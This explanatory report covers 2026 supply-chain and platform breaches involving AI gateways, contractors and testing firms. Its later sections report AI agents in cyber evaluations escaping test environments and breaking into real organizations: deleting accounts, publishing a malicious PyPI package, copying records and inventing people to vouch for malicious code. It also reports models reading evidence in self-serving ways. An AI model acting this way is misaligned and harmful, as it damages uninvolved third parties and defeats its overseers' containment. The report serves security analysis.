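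The figure for pipelines is hard to reconcile with PyPI's 119,000 downloads. It may include material stolen through Trivy, or count some pipelines more than once. The figure for organizations is more plausible, but it covers those whose credentials the malware collected, and intruders entered far fewer. But the researcher Kevin Beaumont found that some stolen keys still worked almost five months after the attack, although the organization concerned insisted that it had replaced them.

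### What makes a gateway worth attacking

An attacker who steals the keys stored in a gateway can get into accounts at several AI providers, as in the earlier example. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes these keys as the most valuable in a company's AI systems.

Keys can also leak from a gateway by accident. In March 2026, LiteLLM reported a bug, unrelated to the attacks, that could copy users' keys in readable form into the gateway's logs. Anyone allowed to read those logs could have used the keys.

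But the March malware also looked for cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to other machines. A compromised version of any other popular package running on the same machines could have collected those too. LiteLLM's popularity probably mattered as much as what it stores. The Next Web reports that security firms estimate LiteLLM is present in 36% of cloud environments.

### The contractor: Mercor

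Mercor has confirmed that it suffered a breach and said it was "one of thousands of companies" affected by the LiteLLM attack, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). The company said it had acted promptly to contain the breach and that outside investigators were at work.

In its statement, Mercor did not explain how the intruders got from the malicious package into its systems. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) relays unconfirmed reports that they used a stolen credential for Mercor's private network. If they are correct, the malware most likely collected that credential from a machine that had installed LiteLLM. This is an inference, but it would fit how TeamPCP works. Investigators at the cloud security company Wiz found that the group automatically checks which stolen credentials still work and, within 24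 hours of that check, begins exploring the accounts they open.

Most details about the stolen data come from the hackers themselves. Lapsus$, an extortion group, claimed to have about four terabytes of Mercor's data: 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database and roughly three terabytes of video interviews and identity documents. The group also published samples, which appeared to include internal messages and recordings of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. The samples make it likely that Lapsus$ had some genuine data, but they don't show how much.

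It is also unclear how Lapsus$ got the data. Security researchers believe TeamPCP had begun working with Lapsus$, so one group may have stolen the credentials and passed them to the other. GRC Report's *Meta Hits Pause on Mercor* (2026) describes TeamPCP as the more likely culprit for the whole breach, despite the claims made under the Lapsus$ name.

### The customers: OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta

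Mercor's customers were exposed whether or not they had installed LiteLLM, because Mercor held material about how they train their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have not confirmed losing any of this material. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the breach did not affect its users' data, but that the company was still checking whether its proprietary datasets were exposed, according to Benzinga's *Meta halts work with Mercor after major breach* (2026). In early April, The Next Web reported that neither Anthropic nor Meta had commented publicly. Meta paused its work with Mercor, which suggests that it took the risk seriously, but it may have done so before it knew whether anything was missing.

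The loss of training instructions is difficult to confirm from outside. Using a stolen key leaves records, but a competitor could learn from another developer's training instructions without touching that developer's systems. OpenAI's assurance was about its users' data, but Mercor's work was producing training data, and whether that work was exposed is the more sensitive question.

### Did the Mercor breach help outsiders reach Mythos?

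One report suggests that information from the Mercor breach helped people get into another company's systems. Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected companies and nonprofits. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, relaying a Bloomberg investigation, reports that a small group got access anyway. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had some access to Anthropic's services. The group had learned from the Mercor breach how Anthropic named earlier models, and used this to guess the model's online location.

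The group reportedly asked Mythos only for simple things, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. If the report is right, the harm was small, but the breach had spread from Mercor to Anthropic through information alone. Anthropic could have changed its naming system if it had known that somebody had learned it, but revoking a key stolen from Mercor would not have prevented this.

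But knowing a model's address should not be enough to use it. In this version of events, the group also needed the contractor's access, and Anthropic's systems must have accepted that access for a model the contractor had no permission to use. Checking whether the contractor's account was allowed to use Mythos would have kept the group out, even though it had the correct address. The group also used ordinary internet research tools, so it might have found the address without Mercor's data.

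The Mythos episode seems a plausible example of information from one breach helping to cause another, but its link to Mercor is unconfirmed. Tom's Hardware goes too far in concluding that Anthropic was breached because Mercor was. Information from the Mercor breach may have saved the group involved some time, but the failure to limit the contractor's access looks more important. The article also traces the LiteLLM breach to a different supplier, while LiteLLM itself traces it to Trivy.

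### The second LiteLLM attack

In October, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM, this time because of a key that the company knew it had exposed. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's final account, which corrects some of its earlier updates.

On May 27, somebody at LiteLLM put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to an internal system that the company used to run AI agents. LiteLLM soon noticed, removed the file from view and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. An attacker used that key on October 10.

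The agents' system held a GitHub token so that agents could propose changes to LiteLLM's code. Proposing changes requires fairly limited permissions, but this token belonged to the owner of the company's GitHub organization and gave its holder all the owner's powers. GitHub had issued it after the owner passed a two-step login, so the attacker did not have to pass one. With the token, the attacker could control every repository and collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers. In LiteLLM's other internal systems, the attacker mainly looked for keys to AI providers.

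Publishing a release normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week, the company had relaxed this rule to speed up releases, so that one engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used one stolen token to start the release and another to approve it. The original rule might not have stopped the attack, because the owner's token had permission to remove it. But removing it would have left a more noticeable record, which Jensen and Wang believe the attacker was trying to avoid.

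The malicious version appeared at about 11:40 UTC on October 21. LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, and PyPI users could not install it after 13:23. Ready-to-run copies on other registries stayed up until 14:20, partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the release, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. Criminals use such access to run AI services at the victim's expense. Replacing credentials the next morning would have been too late to prevent that first attempt. As of October 26, no organization had publicly confirmed a breach resulting from the release.

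### How the two attacks compare

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First way in | A malicious scanner in the build pipeline | A master key exposed in a public repository |
| How the attackers published | Directly to PyPI | Through LiteLLM's own release process |
| Time on PyPI | About 40 minutes by LiteLLM's account, 2 hours 32 minutes by PyPI's | About 1 hour 45 minutes |
| Downloads | More than 119,000 | About 49,000 |
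| LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copies | Clean | Malicious |

The October attack was harder for a careful customer to detect. In March, anyone who used LiteLLM's official ready-to-run copies was safe, because LiteLLM built those with pinned packages. In October those copies were malicious too. LiteLLM had begun signing them after the March attack so that customers could check where they came from, but the attacker controlled the pipeline that built and signed the October release, so the malicious copies had valid signatures.

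The October malware was also better suited to attacking a gateway. Besides general credentials, it took AI providers' keys from the gateway's database, according to Cornelißen. The lower download count is therefore weak evidence that the second attack did less damage. PyPI and Wiz may also have counted downloads differently, and the October version was probably available for less time.

Both chains depended on someone failing to finish revoking credentials after a known exposure. The Trivy team replaced most of its credentials on March 1 and lost control of its releases 18 days later. LiteLLM was harmed by that mistake and improved its release process, but it left its own master key active after exposing it in May. The company has since acknowledged that its improvements after March did not prevent the October attack. They mostly protected the release pipeline, and the attacker had an account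 that could change the pipeline itself.

There is no public evidence that the same people carried out both attacks. Australian police have charged two men who they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack, while the October attacker remains unidentified.

### Which AI developers have confirmed harm?

A different package attack reached OpenAI and Mistral through TanStack in May 2026, and both companies have confirmed harm. OpenAI lost some credentials, and infected versions of Mistral's packages went out to the public. According to LiteLLM's May 2026 *Security Update*, the wider attack affected more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI, including Mistral's. LiteLLM was unaffected because it connects directly to Mistral's models and never installs Mistral's package.

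The evidence is weaker in other cases. At the start of April, Databricks, which sells data and AI software, was investigating a claim that the TeamPCP campaign had affected it but had not confirmed a breach. On March 30 and 31, attackers poisoned Axios, a popular JavaScript package. Google attributed that attack to a suspected North Korean group. Hartman notes that the attackers used a stolen publishing token of the kind TeamPCP had been collecting, but nobody had established where that token came from.

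Public confirmations probably understate the harm. As of April 1, a week after the first LiteLLM attack, Hartman could list only Mercor as having officially acknowledged a breach through LiteLLM. By August, security firms put the number of exposed organizations in the thousands. Many may have replaced their credentials in time, but others may have found a breach and not disclosed it, or never looked for one.

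## What happens when a service that holds other companies' keys or data is breached?

The intruder can often do whatever the service could do for its customers. If the service stores working keys, the intruder can use them to get into customers' accounts at other companies. If it stores only contact details, the intruder can write convincing fraudulent emails with them but needs another way to get into the accounts. In April 2026, the hosting company Vercel disclosed a breach that began at Context.ai, a small AI startup, and exposed secrets belonging to Vercel's customers. That October, attackers broke into a series of similar services, apparently looking for customers' stored keys to AI models.

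### How a service acts for its customers

An AI assistant that edits documents overnight can't ask its user to approve every request. So if the documents are in a Google account, Google issues a refresh token along with the access token, and the assistant's maker stores both, as Agarwal explains in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You* (2026). The access token usually expires within hours, but the refresh token can last for months and lets the assistant get new access tokens without involving the user. A thief usually also needs the assistant's own credential to use a refresh token, but the maker may well store that credential on the same servers.

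A customer creates an API key (a key that lets a program use an online service) at one company and gives a copy to another. Hosting platforms collect many of these keys because the applications they run need them. Developers enter the keys as environment variables, which are settings that the platform passes to a program when it starts. The program needs the actual key, so even if the platform encrypts its stored keys, it must be able to decrypt them.

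A service can also have access to a customer's account without holding any of the customer's secrets. Qubole processes data in its customers' cloud accounts, and customers had set up roles in their Amazon accounts that trusted Qubole's account. *Trusted by Default* (Morrow, Johnstone and Read, 2026) reports that in October 2026, an attacker with credentials from Qubole's account used those roles at several customers to collect secrets and read stored files. The customers had no key of their own to replace, so ending the attacker's access required revoking Qubole's credentials or changing the roles so they no longer trusted Qubole's account.

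### Why misuse looks like normal activity

A thief with a stolen password may still have to pass a second check, such as a code sent to the owner's phone. A stolen OAuth token bypasses that check because the user already signed in when approving the app. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) adds that these tokens keep working after the user changes the password, and that companies rarely review them after approval.

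The company that receives the stolen token sees a familiar app making its usual kind of request. A thief is probably even harder to spot when the app is an AI agent, because an agent's normal behavior varies so much. An agent preparing a presentation might open dozens of files that nobody has read for months, and so might an intruder looking for passwords.

Checking for access from an unusual location doesn't help if the intruder works from inside the provider's systems. It is also less reliable when the provider runs on rented machines whose addresses change, as many do. Investigators may start after the relevant logs have been deleted. Trend Micro notes that on many plans Google keeps them for only six months by default.

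### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

In June 2025 Context.ai launched the AI Office Suite, a consumer product whose agents produced documents and could act in a user's other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, according to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026). Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, so Context.ai would not have appeared on a list of Vercel's suppliers.

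The breach probably began in February 2026 with malware on a Context.ai employee's computer. Hudson Rock, a firm that tracks stolen credentials, said it had access to the infected machine and found that the malware had taken logins for Google Workspace and other services. The employee had been downloading cheats for the game Roblox, according to The Stack, a technology news site. Hudson Rock linked this infection to the Vercel breach because it was the only recent compromise at Context.ai in the firm's records. That inference is reasonable, but the firm presumably doesn't see every intrusion. Trend Micro lists the infection as confirmed, based partly on a statement from Context.ai that doesn't mention malware.

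In March, an intruder got into Context.ai's Amazon cloud account. Context.ai noticed, hired CrowdStrike, identified and notified one affected customer, and shut down the account and the consumer product. It did not realize that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens. The shutdown would not by itself have cancelled the tokens, because Google had issued them and would accept them until they expired or somebody revoked them.

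The intruder used one of the tokens to get into the Vercel employee's Google Workspace account. Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder took over that account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into an internal environment. The intruder then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. Vercel has not explained exactly how the intruder got from the Google account to its internal systems.

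Vercel's customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which stops anyone from reading its value later. The intruder got only unmarked variables. The setting was off by default, so a database password stayed readable unless the developer turned it on. Trend Micro argues that few people use a protection they have to switch on for each secret, which seems right. Vercel has since announced stronger defaults.

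A table in Trend Micro's article lists these variables as unencrypted, but Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said the company encrypts all of them in storage. Vercel's bulletin supports Rauch, since it describes the intruder decrypting them. The difference would have mattered little to the affected customers, because encryption in storage protects data on a stolen disk or in a copied database, but not from an intruder who can get the platform to decrypt it.

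Vercel has not published how many customers were affected. It describes them as a limited subset, plus a small number found later. Trend Micro estimates that a project commonly has 10 to 30 environment variables. At that rate, 100 affected projects would have exposed 1,000 to 3,000 values, though some would be ordinary settings rather than secrets.

The intruder could have done far more damage by altering Vercel's software. Vercel maintains Next.js, a popular tool for building websites, and a malicious version could have spread much as LiteLLM's did. Vercel worked with GitHub, Microsoft, npm and the security firm Socket to check its npm packages, and found no tampering.

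Vercel traces the breach to Context.ai, while Context.ai points out that Vercel's settings let an employee give an outside app broad access to a company account. Both are right, but Vercel had the more dependable way to prevent the breach. If Vercel had required an administrator to approve new apps, it could have blocked this access without knowing anything about Context.ai's security.

### Corrections to the timeline

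Trend Micro originally dated the start of the attack to around June 2024, which would have meant the intruder went unnoticed for 22 months. On April 21, two days after Vercel's disclosure, it moved the start to February 2026, which cut the period to about two months. That period begins with the infection at Context.ai, so the intruder spent less time than that inside Vercel. Trend Micro also withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform.

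Under the original dates, affected companies would have had to search almost two years of records, far longer than Google's usual six months. The correction made a thorough search much more practical.

Context.ai and Vercel also revised their descriptions of the incident. Context.ai learned of the stolen tokens only in April, partly from information Vercel gave it. Vercel found more compromised accounts when it widened its search. It also found a few compromises that seemed unrelated to the incident and did not appear to have started on its systems. Vercel closed the incident on October 16, six months after disclosing it.

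Some details remain unconfirmed. One Vercel customer reported that OpenAI had warned them on April 10 about a leaked key that they kept only in Vercel. If that is right, somebody had exposed a stolen key nine days before Vercel's announcement, but this is a single report and doesn't show what Vercel knew then. A seller using the name ShinyHunters offered supposed Vercel data for $2 million, but people linked to recent attacks under that name denied involvement. Rauch strongly suspected that the attackers had used AI, because they moved quickly and understood Vercel well. Their speed is weak evidence of this, since ordinary scripts are fast too.

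### Other breaches, by what the service held

The Vercel breach spread so far because each stolen credential gave the intruders access to more credentials. Intruders got quite different things from breaches at other services.

| Service | What intruders could get | What it could open |
|---|---|---|
| Braintrust | Customers' keys to AI providers | Customers' accounts at those providers |
| Northflank and Trigger.dev | Customers' environment variables | Whatever the stored keys and passwords unlock |
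| Fireworks AI | AI chat transcripts and some third-party keys | Some accounts, through the keys |
| Drift | Tokens for customers' sales and support systems | Support records, some containing secrets |
| Mixpanel | Contact and device details | Nothing directly |
| WorkOS | Sales and support records | Nothing directly, as far as is known |

### Keys to AI models

Braintrust helps companies test and monitor their AI products, and to do this it stores the keys they use to reach AI models. On May 4, 2026, it learned that hackers had got into one of its Amazon accounts, which probably gave them access to those keys. It emailed customers the next day and advised all of them to replace their keys. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that Braintrust had confirmed that one customer was affected, and that three others had seen suspicious jumps in their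 use of AI models.

Those jumps may be the clearest sign a customer gets, since each request carries a valid key. A careful thief could avoid causing a noticeable jump, so the count of four customers is best read as a minimum. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that Braintrust probably held keys for Box, Cloudflare, Dropbox, Notion and Stripe, among others. That is an outsider's assessment of who was exposed, and it does not show that anyone misused those companies' keys.

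Attacks on services that hold such keys became much more common in the autumn. Read and McCarthy's *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026) counted at least nine platforms that disclosed incidents in October and added three more in early November. One was the coding tool OpenCode, whose breach may have exposed the keys of 1.4% of its users, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

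Northflank, which hosts applications and databases, received a security alert at 11:43 UTC on October 30, and its engineers were reviewing it a minute later. By 13:58 it was telling customers to assume that the attackers had decrypted every environment variable. By the end of the day, customers had reported unauthorized use of their AI keys (Cornelißen, *Northflank*, 2026). Responding quickly could limit further theft but couldn't recover keys the attackers had already copied.

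The warning about every variable was a precaution, so it doesn't establish how much the attackers took. Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026) reports that Northflank had not disclosed how the attackers got in, how many customers they affected, or which AI providers' keys they used. Northflank noticed that some internet addresses resembled those in Read and McCarthy's report. The same attackers may have been involved, but the resemblance is weak evidence because different attackers often rent the same servers.

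Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for developers' applications, disclosed a breach on November 1. Its chief technology officer, Allam (2026), wrote in *Security Disclosure* that an attacker had accessed some customers' environment variables, and that the company had blocked the method used and emailed the owners of all affected accounts. Allam did not say how many customers were affected or name any AI developer.

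In these cases the intruders could use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models in a customer's name without entering either developer's systems. The customer may get the bill, but the developer could also be harmed if the stolen keys help a competitor copy its work. Railway, another hosting company that attackers hit in October, believes they wanted keys to sell to people who would use them for distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers.

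### Secrets in prompts and support tickets

A service can hold keys by accident. Fireworks AI runs AI models for other companies, including Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Attackers who broke into Fireworks got transcripts of AI chats from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces (Arghire, 2026, *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack*). Notion later reported that the breach had also exposed keys to other companies' services (Gonzales, 2026, *Notion Breach Fallout*). Users may have pasted the keys into their chats, or the model may have read documents that contained them.

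Most of the transcripts could not be matched to a particular customer, which makes it harder to warn the owner of any key that appears in one. The thief can recognize many keys by their format and try them without knowing who owns them.

Together AI, which also runs models for customers, had stored samples of prompts, and an outsider tested secrets found in them. Storing fewer prompts, or first removing anything that looks like a key, would reduce this risk without relying on every user to be careful.

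Support tickets can expose secrets in the same way. In August 2025 intruders used a breach of Drift, Salesloft's chat tool, to read Cloudflare's customer support cases. Cloudflare (2025) told its customers to treat any password or token they had put in a ticket as compromised. Some of these customers had probably never heard of Drift, but Cloudflare kept their tickets in a system that Drift could read.

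### Contact details and business records

Mixpanel analyzed visits to the website where developers manage their use of OpenAI's models. On November 9, 2025, it discovered that an attacker had copied data that included users' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account numbers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) reports that the data contained no passwords, keys or chats. OpenAI therefore did not ask anybody to replace a key, but warned users about fraudulent emails. It also stopped using Mixpanel. In December it clarified that the breach had also affected a limited number of ChatGPT users.

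The attacker could not have logged in to an OpenAI account with these details alone. Such a breach can still spread, but the attacker first has to trick someone into giving up a password. An email that includes the right name and account number is more likely to persuade them.

In the WorkOS breach, the intruder reached an internal sales tool, not the sign-on systems that both OpenAI and Anthropic use. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) lists the data involved as contact details, account histories, information about customers' use of its products, and excerpts from sales calls and support discussions. In its earlier bulletin, *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), WorkOS said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed its sign-on services or the data in them.

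The intruder was an AI agent that a security researcher had been testing with ARTEX, a tool for automated hacking. The agent escaped its test environment, found the sales tool exposed to the internet, and got in with a weak credential that WorkOS had meant only for software development. It first entered on October 25, but WorkOS did not notice until October 30, after the agent had copied records in bulk. An outside forensics firm confirmed that the researcher's agent was responsible. WorkOS has only the researcher's word that nobody else received the data and that all copies are gone.

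WorkOS has not named the affected customers. The sales records could include OpenAI's or Anthropic's, but nothing published shows that they do. Even without passwords, the records could help an attacker impersonate WorkOS convincingly, for example by mentioning a customer's trouble with its sign-on connection and what its staff last told support.

### What decides how far a breach spreads

The damage depends first on what is stolen, because an intruder can use a key directly but can't sign in with just an email address. What a key can do often matters more than how many keys the intruder takes. At Vercel, a single OAuth token was enough to take over an employee's account because the employee had granted an AI tool such broad access. If the grant had covered only documents the tool created, the intruder could probably have read some presentations but not taken over the account.

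Limits on a credential work only if every system enforces them. On October 20, 2026, an attacker stole a credential used by Railway's build machines. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (2026), the credential was meant only for building customers' applications, but an internal scheduling system gave it full trust. The attacker could therefore read variables from other builds and copy Railway's own source code, which made it easier to find further weaknesses. Railway replaced the credential that evening, but the attacker found another way in and eventually decrypted variables from up to 100,000 workspaces, or 1.85% of the total.

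Customers can also limit what attackers can do with a stolen token. Cloudflare lost data through Drift, but Okta, an identity company that also used Drift, did not. The attackers tried Drift's tokens against Okta's customer records, and Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that its controls blocked them.

The longer a secret remains valid, the longer an old mistake in handling it stays dangerous. In October, attackers used administrator tokens belonging to Zeabur, a smaller hosting company, to take about 3.2 million environment variable records from 321,810 accounts. According to *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026), the tokens had no expiry date, had not changed since January 2024, and were missed when Zeabur replaced its credentials after a breach in August. LiteLLM made a similar mistake with the master key it exposed in May. An expiry date of a month or two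 could have protected both companies even though people forgot to replace the secrets.

Very short credential lifetimes help less while the original flaw remains open. Railway's attacker had the build credential for ten hours before the company revoked it. If each credential had expired after an hour, the attacker would have had to keep stealing new ones, and could have done so until Railway fixed the flaw. Railway also asked AI providers to revoke the keys its customers had stored, as Cooper wrote in *Security Disclosure* (2026). A provider that agrees can disable stolen keys without waiting for each customer to read the warning, but it also cuts off every application that still uses them.

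## What risks come from shared testing firms and computing platforms?

A mistake at a shared testing firm can affect several developers' models at once, and a flaw in a shared computing platform can let one customer reach another's data. In 2026, during tests by the same firm, Irregular, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all broke into real organizations that had no part in the tests. None of the developers has reported losing data to a rival this way.

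### Why rivals use the same testers

Before releasing a model, a developer wants to know how much the model could help an attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that outside partners provide an independent assessment and more varied test environments than the company could build alone. Few firms can do this work, which requires building convincing company networks and handling unreleased models with their usual safeguards switched off. Irregular, one of these firms, has only about 45 employees, according to Frenkel, in *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*.

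The work is also urgent. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes running thousands of simulations before a release, usually within 48 to 72 hours. A firm that has already built its scenarios can run them on the next developer's model with little extra work, but any mistakes in the scenarios carry over too.

### Anthropic's review

Anthropic began searching its test records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack. It examined 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access. In six, Claude had reached real organizations from within Irregular's test environment or while interacting with it. Anthropic groups these runs into three incidents. In each, it had asked Claude to break into a fictional company's systems and retrieve a hidden piece of data.

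Four of the runs involved Claude Opus 4.7 and a fictional company whose name matched a real website's. When the model couldn't find the data where it was supposed to be, it found the real company and attacked it. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the most aggressive run, the model also deleted a user's account and read chat histories, according to Anthropic's September assessment.

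In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on the real PyPI. PyPI removed the package within an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies that routinely scan new packages. One company's scanner leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into the company's live database. Like Hugging Face's dataset workers, the scanner was vulnerable because it handled strangers' files while holding valuable credentials.

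An unreleased research model caused the remaining incident. When it couldn't reach its intended target, it scanned about 9,000 others and got into one company's application, partly by using credentials on an exposed debugging page. It stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic later resumed the run from that point many times, and the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the attempts, so it may have been luck that it stopped the first time.

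The July search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for an outside review. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried to end the task eight times, but a fault in Anthropic's test software kept the task running, and the model eventually broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the four known incidents but nothing else as serious. This search provides much better evidence than the July one, though automated tools did most of the reading.

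### The open connection

Anthropic told Claude in its instructions that it had no internet access, but Irregular's environment did have access. Anthropic calls this a misunderstanding between the two companies in some places and a misconfiguration in others. These are different faults, because two companies can misunderstand each other even when every setting is as its owner intended. Irregular says that it sometimes allows internet access because real attackers use it, but that the access in these cases was unintentional. It says it will now document each test's setup more clearly. Neither company has explained exactly which setting was wrong or who was supposed to check it.

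The same route to the internet was open in January and again during the research model's incident, in April or later. Neither company noticed until July. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had relied largely on one layer of defense, the configuration of the environment.

OpenAI's agents had to exploit unknown flaws in a package service to reach the internet in July. Claude did not have to defeat a working barrier, although Mythos 5 got online using credentials it found inside the exercise. Claude's attacks on the organizations were also simple, exploiting weak passwords, services that required no login, and well-known flaws in web applications. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of whether Claude could escape a properly sealed environment. The remedy was also much simpler, since it only required closing the connection and checking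 that it was closed before each test.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had also been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that suited them. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from its incident piece by piece, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in about 1% of its actions.

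Better instructions would have helped somewhat. In reruns of the Mythos 5 incident, a reminder to attack only the named targets stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the model's next action, but only 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Closing the internet connection is more dependable because it works whatever the model believes.

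### Irregular's role at OpenAI and Meta

On July 29, Irregular notified OpenAI of the incident mentioned earlier, in which an OpenAI model attacked a real website that had the same name as a fictional target. OpenAI (2026) says this incident was separate from the Hugging Face attack. Frenkel, in an article originally published in *The New York Times*, counts the Hugging Face attack among Irregular's tests, but the agents in that attack were running in OpenAI's own environment.

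Meta disclosed its incident on August 5. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Meta had told one of its models to hack a fictitious company, and the model broke into a real one whose website used the same name. CTV News reported that a spokesperson for Irregular told Reuters this was the "exact same" problem with the test environment. CTV News also cited a report by The Information that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, altered the company's internal systems.

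Meta's early statements left out much of what Anthropic had published. Meta told Fortune (2026) it would issue a full retrospective after investigating. On August 7, US Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) asked Meta to describe the misconfiguration and say when it had detected the attack and notified the victim.

The developers' models may well have attacked the same company. Irregular writes that different models targeted the matching website and that the incident involved "a few" of its customers. Opus 4.7 also found signs that someone had already been there, including a user account whose email address contained "ctf", the abbreviation for this type of exercise. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances left these traces, but they could have come from Anthropic's other runs, so they don't show that a rival's model was there.

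Irregular says that such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. That rate is low, but 50,000 simulations could still produce up to five attacks on outsiders. Irregular has not published a total. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that the company declined to say whether the problem had affected other clients. Google is also a customer, but nothing published links its models to these incidents.

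### A common supplier is not always a common cause

Irregular argues that the public disclosures all concern one underlying issue from a single evaluation scenario, and so do not describe materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, disputes this in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, pointing out that several incidents can share a root cause. The single-scenario claim also seems inconsistent with Anthropic's account. It fits the attacks on the website with the matching name, but Anthropic's other incidents used different scenarios.

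The several kinds of attack are better described as results of one broad fault in Irregular's environment, unintended internet access. The matching name explains why some models chose a particular victim, but not how they reached it. Choosing names more carefully would have protected that company, but not the security company whose scanner ran Claude's package.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models from several developers, had a separate incident that did not involve Irregular's fault. The institute (2026) reported that agents had acted against real people and organizations during one of its evaluations in late July. It ran 122 tests on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of the tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an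 open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm.

| Who ran the test | Developers whose models attacked outsiders | How the models reached the internet |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | OpenAI | By exploiting flaws in a package service |
| Irregular | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Through access left open by mistake |
| UK AI Security Institute | Anthropic, OpenAI | Through access the tester allowed on purpose |

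Developers could not solve the problem just by replacing Irregular, because its mistake was only part of it. The institute's tests had some of the same weaknesses: the developers' usual safeguards were off, nobody had told the agents clearly what they could do online, and no monitor was ready to stop a run as it went wrong. These practices are common in the industry, so a new tester might well follow them.

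When developers share a tester, a single repair can also protect several of them at once. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that Irregular has cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new containment process. Anthropic now asks every outside organization that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices. If a tester applies these practices to its whole environment, Anthropic's rivals that use the same tester also benefit.

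In the institute's case, access also passed between rivals' agents on a small scale. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public. That agent was almost certainly Mythos 5, since the institute attributed all the other unsanctioned actions to it. Running the two models on separate machines would not have prevented this, because both agents could reach GitHub.

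### Testers as targets

Attackers may also target a testing firm for its access. METR has keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, along with confidential information about how developers train their models (METR, 2026).

In March 2026, attackers stole a METR key from a researcher's personal cloud machine, where a flaw in an application had disabled its login check. They used AI models through METR's account for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of free credits from the models' developer. METR's practice of separating access to public models from more sensitive access limited the damage, since the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access beyond those.

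In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models probed METR's public systems. METR had accidentally put some sensitive model data in a database meant for less sensitive material, and a bug in a public tool could have exposed the data. An outside researcher reported the bug. METR's records show no sign that the attackers found the bug, although they had briefly tested the same tool.

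METR will probably hold more confidential material as a result of recent incidents. Besides its study of OpenAI's agents, it has agreed to investigate the four incidents at Anthropic, whose employees may share confidential information with it. The UK institute also plans to involve METR in a review. The cases are easier to compare if one experienced organization examines them all, but that organization also becomes a more valuable target.

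### How platforms keep customers apart

Testing and hosting AI models both involve running code that nobody fully trusts. A tester may need thousands of machines for a few days, and renting them is usually cheaper than owning them. A model-hosting company loads files from strangers, and some model formats can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. The companies that provide these machines save money by sharing them among customers.

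Shared computing platforms often run each customer's program in its own container. Containers on one machine share its operating system, so a flaw there can let a program escape its container and get into the others. Virtual machines offer stronger separation because each has its own operating system. GPUs add another risk because a container needs special software to use them, and part of that software runs with high privileges on the host machine.

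Even customers on separate machines may share other parts of the platform, such as storage or the queue that delivers requests to models. If a program can get a credential that works across all customers, it doesn't need to escape from its container to reach other customers' data.

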